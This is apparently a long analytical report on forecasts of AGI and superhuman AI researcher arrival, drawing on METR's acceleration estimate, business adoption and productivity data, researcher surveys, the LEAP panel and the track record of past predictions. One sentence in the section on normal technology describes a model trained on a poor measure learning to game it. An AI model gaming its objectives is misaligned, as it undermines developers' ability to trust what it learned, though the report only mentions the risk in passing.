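The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the increase to 1.9 times the old pace, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace about 1.7-fold. The team then used its model to reproduce the AI 2027 scenario, which reached the same speed-up around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. By this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario, though it had been behind on most other measures.

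Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn this into a date for SAR:

| Method | Median or central date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep the August model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold pace in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rate at which each index point adds more uplift | July or December 2027 |
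| Extend Anthropic's records of how much research work AI does | late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple feedback model | some time in 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of uplift | mid-2028 |

Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. The straight-line extrapolation of taste assumes no further acceleration, yet it still gives 2027 because the recent pace is so much faster than the old one.

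The February date is the most fragile. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so keeping only the simulations that reached it leaves the few with the most extreme inputs. In the median simulation of those kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because most of the simulations it had kept were accelerating even faster than that.

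Filtering also treats METR's estimate as a fact, although METR considered it very uncertain. Suppose the August forecast was right to give a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, and METR's findings are ten times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it is smaller. The chance that it is that large is then (10 × 0.04)/(10 × 0.04 + 0.96), or 29%. Someone who thinks the August model was badly wrong should put this chance much higher, and the model's reliance on guesses is a good reason to think it was.

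The August model assigned the speed-up such a low probability partly because speeding up overall progress takes much more labour than it seems to. By Cotra's method, for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithms must improve 2.3 times as fast. That takes over five times the research labour if compute for experiments grows no faster than before. Kokotajlo's August inputs implied a coding uplift of only about 2.5 by early November, and coding is only part of research. If Anthropic increased experimental compute in proportion to labour, 2.3 times the labour is enough, and METR's result is much less surprising. The forecasters looked for errors in both the model's inputs and its structure, but they called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

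Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but thinks some people are overreacting, and that many of them should have moved their dates months earlier because of what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting. Naam thinks the whole approach overstates what AI can do at work. At 80% reliability, the time horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own research and 114 times as long as Google's. This objection applies less to the November methods, because they start from the pace of progress inside Anthropic instead of from time horizons. But that pace is measured mostly on well-specified tasks.

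The methods give similar dates partly because several of them use METR's report. Of the two that depend on it least, extrapolating Anthropic's automation records gives late 2027, and extrapolating its staff's reported uplift gives mid-2028. Neither accounts for AI speeding up progress further, which would make both dates earlier, and staff may exaggerate their uplift, which would make the mid-2028 date later. Without METR's estimate, a forecaster can still expect SAR within about two years, but has much less reason to think that arrival in 2027 is more likely than not.

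## Economic evidence and the case for longer timelines

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. A few weeks earlier, three quarters of American businesses had told the Census Bureau that they had not used AI in the previous two weeks. Many people with long timelines start from this contrast, but it supports long timelines for some milestones more than for others. Transformative AI can't arrive without changing economic statistics, but a SAR could work inside one company and barely affect them.

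### Revenue and investment

Of all the economic figures, revenue fits short timelines best. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. That is about 0.3% of American GDP, although some of the customers are abroad. The total would reach a tenth of today's GDP in autumn 2029 if it tripled every year, or in summer 2031 if it only doubled.

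Revenue shows that customers value today's AI, as Schubert argued, but it doesn't show which abilities AI still lacks or whether the next customers will be as easy to win as programmers were. It is also little evidence of when a SAR will arrive, because a company can use a model for its own research before selling it to anyone.

Investment is much larger. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP. Furman, a Harvard economist, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much this has raised output. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but companies imported about three quarters of what they bought, so GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would have been. Including the stock market boom doubles the effect to 0.6%.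 These estimates reflect the building of data centres and shareholders feeling richer, and would be the same if AI turned out to be useless, so they are not evidence about its abilities.

### Adoption

The share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms use it more, with the same survey showing 40.7% for firms with at least 250 staff and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Older Census figures are lower partly because, until November 2025, the question covered only the production of goods and services.

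New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. For businesses using AI, that ratio rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in less than eleven months. If it keeps growing at that pace, half of businesses will use AI by the end of 2028 and 90% by spring 2033. This is fast for a new technology, but a business counts as a user even if one employee asked a chatbot one question.

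Most use is still light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives who used it themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit from AI, and that share had stopped growing.

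Employment figures can look more reassuring than they are. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 95.7% of businesses in a Census survey last winter said AI had not changed the size of their workforce, while the rest split almost evenly between increases and cuts. But only about 18% of businesses were using AI then. If all the changes happened at those businesses, AI changed the size of the workforce at nearly a quarter of them.

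### Productivity

Economists disagree about whether AI has already raised productivity. American output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain, grew by only 0.07% after an adjustment for how hard firms were working their existing staff and machines. Federal Reserve economists also question AI's role in Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, because most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread.

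Others think productivity growth has begun to accelerate. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that firms are now on the rising part of a "J-curve", in which a new technology lowers productivity while people learn to use it, then raises it. The economist Alex Imas, who keeps a running review called *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first saw no effect in national data but changed his mind in March after a large upward revision.

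Furman calls the signs "debatable and not large". *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports that in July Furman expected annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. After a decade, workers would produce about 10% more per hour than if growth had stayed at 1.5%. That would be a large gain, but nothing like an industrial revolution. EIG, an American think tank, describes a slightly smaller rise, to 2.2%, as "hardly unprecedented".

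Given today's revenue, we should expect AI's economic effect to be small. Suppose every dollar that customers spend on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lets them produce three dollars' worth of extra output. That extra output would total $300 billion, or 0.9% of American GDP even if every customer were American. Spread over three years, it would add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If the contribution then doubled every year, it would exceed 7% of GDP three years later. We therefore can't tell from current productivity data whether AI's contribution is about to level off or grow explosively.

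### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument for slow change. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took a long time to transform society. After a technology is invented, companies must build useful products from it, and people and organisations must learn to use them and rearrange their work. These later stages depend on human habits, laws and institutions, so better models do little to speed them up. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades".

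This argument is about when AI will change the economy and doesn't predict when AGI will arrive. It would still hold if a company built AGI tomorrow. Narayanan (2026) acknowledges a further limit in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying the framework is right "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that improves AI.

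In September Narayanan explained why he didn't see such a break in Anthropic's records of how much research work Claude leads. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, and people to keep the essential work in between that is hard to write down. That would leave a human bottleneck even if AI did every specified task. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code and release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He also warns that researchers can each become more productive while science as a whole slows down, especially if they all get their ideas from similar models.

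The main reply is that AI companies could automate their own research long before the rest of the economy changes, because they don't have to wait for customers, regulators or cautious managers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that AI research is unusually easy to automate because much of it has measurable goals, such as predicting unseen text better or learning an unfamiliar video game faster. AI that was good only at this research could make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting models would be far better at other work too.

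Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replies that choosing a good measure is most of the difficulty, because a model trained to score well on a bad one will learn to game it. Patel answers that methods developed for one measure have often proved useful for many others. For example, researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it now generates images as well as text.

METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. This is some evidence against Narayanan's precedent, because it concerns how fast the models improve, not how much code engineers produce. But METR measured mostly well-specified tasks, where Narayanan would expect AI to help most. Research could still speed up a lot if humans were needed for only a small part of it. In Kwa's model, for example, it speeds up tenfold when AI does 90% of the tasks. Narayanan's argument therefore requires unspecified work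 to be a large share of research, and nobody has measured that share.

### Ege Erdil's case

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, thinks AI still lacks many of the abilities that human work requires, and that companies can't automate research far ahead of the wider economy. If AI needs many more abilities, and developers need data, chips and experience from the rest of the economy to produce them, faster researchers will spend more of their time waiting for those inputs.

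The evidence on data is mixed. Forethought's point that skills from reinforcement learning transfer poorly between tasks supports Erdil's view. Patel replies that he and Han found that AI researchers had improved public training data mainly by filtering it better and generating more synthetic data, which takes no knowledge of other fields. But their study covered only pre-training, so it did not test whether AI researchers can teach a model to manage a factory or judge a legal strategy without help from people who do those jobs.

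Erdil's latest forecast is closer to the short-timelines camp than his reputation suggests. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation with Erdil and Kokotajlo published on 27 November, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil would move to even odds if he saw evidence that was four times as likely if such an explosion is coming than if it isn't. His median for full automation is 2040, less than 14 years away, and full automation is a much more demanding milestone than a SAR.

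### Toby Ord's list of errors

The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford, thinks people on all sides reason badly about timelines. 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, sets out 14 errors. Eight of them tend to make forecasts too early:

- treating AI research as mere programming
- treating it as "hill-climbing", in which researchers make small changes and keep whatever raises a score
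- assuming that the current benchmark is the last one AI has to beat
- extrapolating a trend without knowing where the finish line is
- assuming that compute and other inputs will keep growing at the same rate
- confusing intelligence with the ability to do a job
- expecting all abilities to arrive together
- trusting a model because its answers sound impressive.

Another four mistakes concern how people make and read forecasts. People predict what could happen instead of what will, quote a single year without its uncertainty, use the same word for different milestones, and dismiss experts who disagree. The remaining two concern what to do under uncertainty. People treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual, and they choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good.

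Ord supports his warning about benchmarks with the history of mathematics. Mathematicians once spent about half their time on numerical calculation, until calculators took it over. Software later took over much of algebra. Each time, mathematicians moved on to harder work. AI can now prove difficult theorems, but Ord has not seen it invent a new branch of mathematics, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. There may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten. People have been wrong about the last layer before, but we can't learn from this history how many are left, so it is a better reason for a wide forecast than for a late one.

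He also doubts that the recent large gains in mathematics and coding will carry over to work without quick, reliable feedback. To learn to run a profitable café the way models learn mathematics, an AI might first have to run 100,000 cafés at a loss.

Even a superintelligent system might start work like a brilliant graduate, without the experience that senior jobs require. Someone who runs a large company has learned from crises and business cycles, and running more copies of the system wouldn't let it learn from events that haven't happened yet. Ord thinks the need for experience could add a delay of between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. The delay should be shortest in AI research itself, because experiments often give results within days and the AI company's records are already in the data centre. His argument therefore supports a longer delay for the transformation of the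 economy than for a SAR.

Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038. He means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred, which leaves roughly a 10% chance that it arrives before mid-2029. He recorded the interview in July, four months before METR's report. That report suggests that progress can speed up a lot without AI doing the creative work he considers missing, though it doesn't show that AI can do that work.

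### Observations that would separate the two views

The best evidence will come from the pace of progress inside AI companies as AI takes over more of the research. Narayanan expects no sudden change even if AI does nearly all the specified tasks. He is probably wrong about the bottleneck if the pace keeps rising while the supply of chips grows no faster than before. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion will look doubtful if the pace stays near its present level as AI's share of the work approaches 100%.

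In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) offers a stricter test, based on how much progress would slow if the people left. She had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could lose all its technical staff and still progress at more than 75% of its previous speed. No company will try this, but one could leave a single area of research to AI for a few months and compare the results with those of a human-led team.

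Models' performance on skills that developers have not specifically trained would test Erdil's claim about missing abilities. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both sides could accept those predictions. The evidence against him would be stronger if models began to run projects well in fields where nobody had built a training environment.

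Whether a SAR arrives by the end of 2027 will also be evidence about timelines, though its arrival would be stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of a SAR by then, another gives 10%, and an observer trusts them equally. If a SAR arrives, the observer should put 86% on the first forecaster's view. If it doesn't, the observer should still put 31% on that view, so the case for very short timelines would be weaker but not refuted.

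It will take longer to judge between the views from employment and productivity data. In a July note, the Federal Reserve (2026) proposes monitoring whether AI's effects spread from investment to the labour market and to productivity across the economy. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says there is "still zero job from 2022" that AI can do from start to finish. If that changes in many occupations within a year or two of a SAR, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about how slowly AI spreads. If a SAR arrives in 2027 and productivity is still growing at 2.5% a year in 2035, they will have been right about the economy, even though the forecasters with short timelines were right about when a SAR would arrive.

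## Surveys and forecasting panels

A forecaster can also ask many informed people for a date and pool their answers. AI researchers, superforecasters and company leaders have given dates for human-level AI ranging from about 2027 to the next century. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, and the rest comes from how the questions were worded, who answered them and how the answers were combined.

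### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. It asked some about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It told both groups to consider only what is feasible and to ignore cases where being human matters in itself, such as serving on a jury.

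Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these dates for a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the year after ChatGPT's release. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

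The title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the answers to the 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the expected dates moved closer again. A newer survey concerns policy more than dates. More than half of the AI researchers in it favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, as Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

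### Why occupations come 69 years after tasks

An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply in 2047, they could presumably do every occupation by then too. Yet in all three surveys, the forecast dates for tasks and for occupations were more than 60 years apart. AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views, and the wording is the most likely explanation for the gap.

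The earlier questions may have mattered most. People in the occupations group first gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They were then asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to say when that would happen. They therefore had a very hard case in mind when they reached the question about full automation. People in the tasks group weren't asked these earlier questions and may have pictured typical tasks instead of the hardest ones. They were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, an instruction the other group did not get. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which difference produced the gap.

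A second change of wording doubled the forecast time to HLMI. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first version and 34 in the second. The raw answers in Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, show the same pattern. The median answer for when the chance would reach 50% was 20 years, but the median answer for the chance within 20 years was 30%.

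Grace and colleagues tried a third, less direct approach. They asked respondents what percentage of the way to human-level performance AI had come in their own area since they started working in it. If someone answered 40% after ten years, the remaining 60% would take another 15 years at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042.

These effects are larger than the 13-year shift that followed ChatGPT, so we can't take either 2047 or 2116 as what AI researchers believe. The shift is more informative because the question wording stayed the same. But most readers have only heard the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for either milestone, of which six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both.

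### How pooling changes the answer

Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance in five years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then, for every year, took the mean of everyone's probabilities. It could have taken the median instead. An invented panel of three shows the difference:

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 | 50% date |
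|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 50% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 2030 |
| Forecaster B | 2% | 10% | 40% | 80% | 2070 |
| Forecaster C | 0% | 5% | 20% | 60% | 2090 |
| Mean of the probabilities | 17% | 37% | 53% | 80% | 2056 |
| Median of the probabilities | 2% | 10% | 40% | 80% | 2070 |

One confident forecaster moves the panel's 50% date 14 years earlier if the panel uses the mean. The median is B's forecast, so A could say 2030 or 2065 without changing the panel's 50% date. Averaging the three forecasters' own 50% dates gives 2063, but this method works poorly on real answers because a few of them are enormous. In the 2023 survey, the mean answer for how long it would take until full automation was 90% likely was about a million years, while the median was 100 years.

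For the real survey, Adamczewski found that switching from the mean to the median changed the 50% dates little but lowered the probabilities for early years and raised them for late ones. He slightly prefers the median, with "very low" confidence that it is better.

Adamczewski's other change, which had a much larger effect, was to treat tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and give them equal weight. The pooled forecast then gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling stops people from quoting whichever date suits them, but if both wordings distort respondents' answers, their true belief may not lie halfway between. Adamczewski advises against quoting 2073 alone and prefers to say that experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

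Respondents disagreed even more than that range suggests. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 a probability below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. When asked about occupations, many were nearly certain that full automation would be feasible by 2100 and many others were nearly certain that it would not, so a pooled probability of around 50% for a year like that matches very few respondents' own estimates.

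### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which asked superforecasters about Cotra's inputs in its 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, includes computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

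The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that passes two tests. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same summary has a different definition, on which AI must beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

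The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is therefore conditional, and the overall median is later. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so around 2057. By the same arithmetic, the experts gave about a 20% chance by 2039. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

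Another question in the same wave seems to give a more aggressive forecast. The institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Together, these give a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture, which is close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. The forecast for AGI by nearly the same date was about 20%. AI might transform society without passing such a strict test for AGI. But the 35% is also a mean, while the AGI figures are medians, and a minority of panelists with very high probabilities would raise the mean without affecting the median.

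The panel's long-run dates seem to assume slower progress than METR has measured. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. If the ratio between the time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability is still what it was for GPT-5, METR's 27-hour figure for 50% implies a horizon of about five hours at 80% today. Even at the old doubling time of seven months, that would reach eight hours in spring 2027. The experts' forecasts for a hard programming benchmark were also too low, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges. This is a reason to trust their dates less, but it doesn't prove them wrong about 2050, since they may expect the last jobs to be much harder than software tasks.

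### Forecasting what a panel will agree on

Nobody has an agreed test for whether AGI exists, so the institute asked whether more than half of its panelists would say that it does. This guarantees that the question will have an answer, but panelists may not agree that AGI exists until years after it arrives. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035, and expects colleagues to argue about it until 2040, should answer 2040. With a definition that covers every non-physical occupation, a dispute about one that is hard to automate could delay agreement for years.

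For an earlier LEAP question, in summer 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, presented this as a "23% chance" of rapid progress, and a commenter on it objected that the result had been "quite significantly misreported".

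The commenter was right, because a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 60% chance, and thinks that 90% of the panel will choose it if it happens and nobody will if it doesn't. The most likely vote share is then 90% and the average is 54%, while the panelist's probability is 60%. The institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. By then, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) and others had repeated the original wording.

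Critics also objected that people who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario had no lower option. Even in that scenario, AI could do about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that the wording "best matching" let these people choose "slow", and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

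The AGI question in wave 8 avoids the confusion about vote shares because respondents estimate the probability that a majority will agree. The 80% is therefore the probability of agreement about AGI, not of AGI itself.

### Company leaders and their staff

Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates. In October 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether an AI with only the knowledge available in 1911 could work out general relativity. On 25 November, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, Digg reported. Legg uses that term for AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, a much lower bar than rediscovering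 general relativity.

Their employees also expect fast progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic with American adults. 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and less about how that would affect jobs.

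### Why the groups give different dates

Definitions explain some of the spread. "Every task" includes wiring a house and performing surgery, while LEAP and the company leaders leave out physical work. A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus requires a general AI to assemble a complicated model car as well as pass tests of knowledge and conversation. But definitions can't explain all of the spread, because LEAP's experts gave a slightly later date than AI Impacts' researchers, even though their milestone was easier in this respect and they had two and a half more years of progress to look at.

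Survey results also depend on who answers, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI progress tend to expect a lot of it. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the volunteers who had made forecasts for 2025 gave a median forecast of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task.

AI Impacts tried to avoid this by writing to every researcher it could find, paying those who took part and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. According to Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods, 15% responded, and only about one in ten respondents had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. She found that people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier and were less likely to respond, which made the survey's dates slightly too late. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas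 Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many of the questions were written from an "existential-risk perspective". Sarma and colleagues point out that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about it, a problem that no change to the invitation can fix.

Researchers' views also differ by employer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. That could be because sceptics stay in universities, because company staff see stronger models, or because colleagues influence one another.

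Company leaders also have a financial reason to give early dates, since they are raising enormous sums on the promise of rapid progress. That is a good reason to discount their public forecasts, but it explains less of what their staff say. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They asked the American government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of that research. People who only wanted to attract investment would be unlikely to ask for this. Insiders also have better information. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose when it included models that the public had not seen.

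The time people spend on their answers varies just as much. AI Impacts' respondents took about a quarter of an hour to complete the whole survey, most of which was not about timelines. Grace says there is little reason to think their forecasts are highly reliable, but defends them as better than the unstated guesses on which policy would otherwise rest. The AI Futures Project's forecasters work on timelines for a living and have considered far more of the evidence. But they also share colleagues, models and assumptions, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters.

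Finally, the surveys are older than some of the most important evidence. AI Impacts' 2023 respondents answered before the first reasoning models existed. LEAP's eighth wave closed six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which led many forecasters to move their dates earlier. Hassabis gave his estimate before that assessment and Legg after it. LEAP's panelists would probably give earlier dates now, but perhaps not much earlier. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, while METR's measured horizons grew several-fold, the experts' average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's ten-point scale.

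## How accurate past AI forecasts have been

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, and one way to choose between them is to check which forecasters have been right before. Nobody has built AGI, so the record consists of forecasts of things like benchmark scores, revenue and jobs, plus predictions that AGI would arrive by dates that have now passed. The record contains large errors in both directions. Many famous older forecasts were too early, while most forecasts of AI's abilities since 2021 have been too late.

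### Calibration and scoring

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. For example, someone who uses the yearly average chance of rain as the forecast for every day is calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

The Brier score, the usual measure in forecasting tournaments, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that seven out of ten events happen:

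| Forecast | Score on each event that happens | Score on each that doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all ten | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% for all ten | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 90% for the seven, 10% for the other three | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who said 90% every time did no better than one who said 50%, because the three misses added so much to the score. Exaggerating never improves the expected score. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* = *q*.

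A single event can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027 and another gives 10%. Neither forecast can be scored until SAR arrives or the deadline passes. If it arrives in time, their Brier scores (lower is better) will be 0.16 and 0.81, and if it doesn't, 0.36 and 0.01. One forecaster will score better, but either outcome is compatible with both probabilities.

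Even a moderate number of outcomes is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If 20 independent events each have a 70% chance, about 14 should happen, but any number from 10 to 18 would be unsurprising. Ten is also the expected number if the true chances were 50%. AGI forecasters therefore have to rely on their record on other questions, which may not indicate how accurate they are about AGI. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions are much tidier than the problems people face in practice.

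### Forecasts that were too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Many similar predictions followed. For *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and like older predictions that had already failed.

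These failures are weaker evidence of a bias towards early dates than they seem, because until someone builds AGI, a predicted date can fail only by being too early. Simon's prediction failed in 1985, but if he had predicted 2100, his prediction could not have failed yet, however bad it was. The clustering is stronger evidence that the forecasts were unreliable. If people in the 1970s and people in the 2000s both thought AGI was about 20 years away, at least one group badly misjudged how far away it was.

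In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts this as a miss. The number of American radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. These figures are a better test of Hinton's advice than of his claim about what deep learning could do. Hospitals might need more radiologists even if software read scans better, because radiologists have other duties and cheaper readings could lead doctors to order more scans.

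Company leaders have also made predictions that did not come true on time. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and it was not doing so by September 2025. Infobae reported, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The prediction had therefore come true at one company within 18 months, but not necessarily anywhere else.

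Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger also lists both predictions as missed. Only one of the five forecasts it has settled came true. But the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims attract more attention than careful ones, so its results are weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general.

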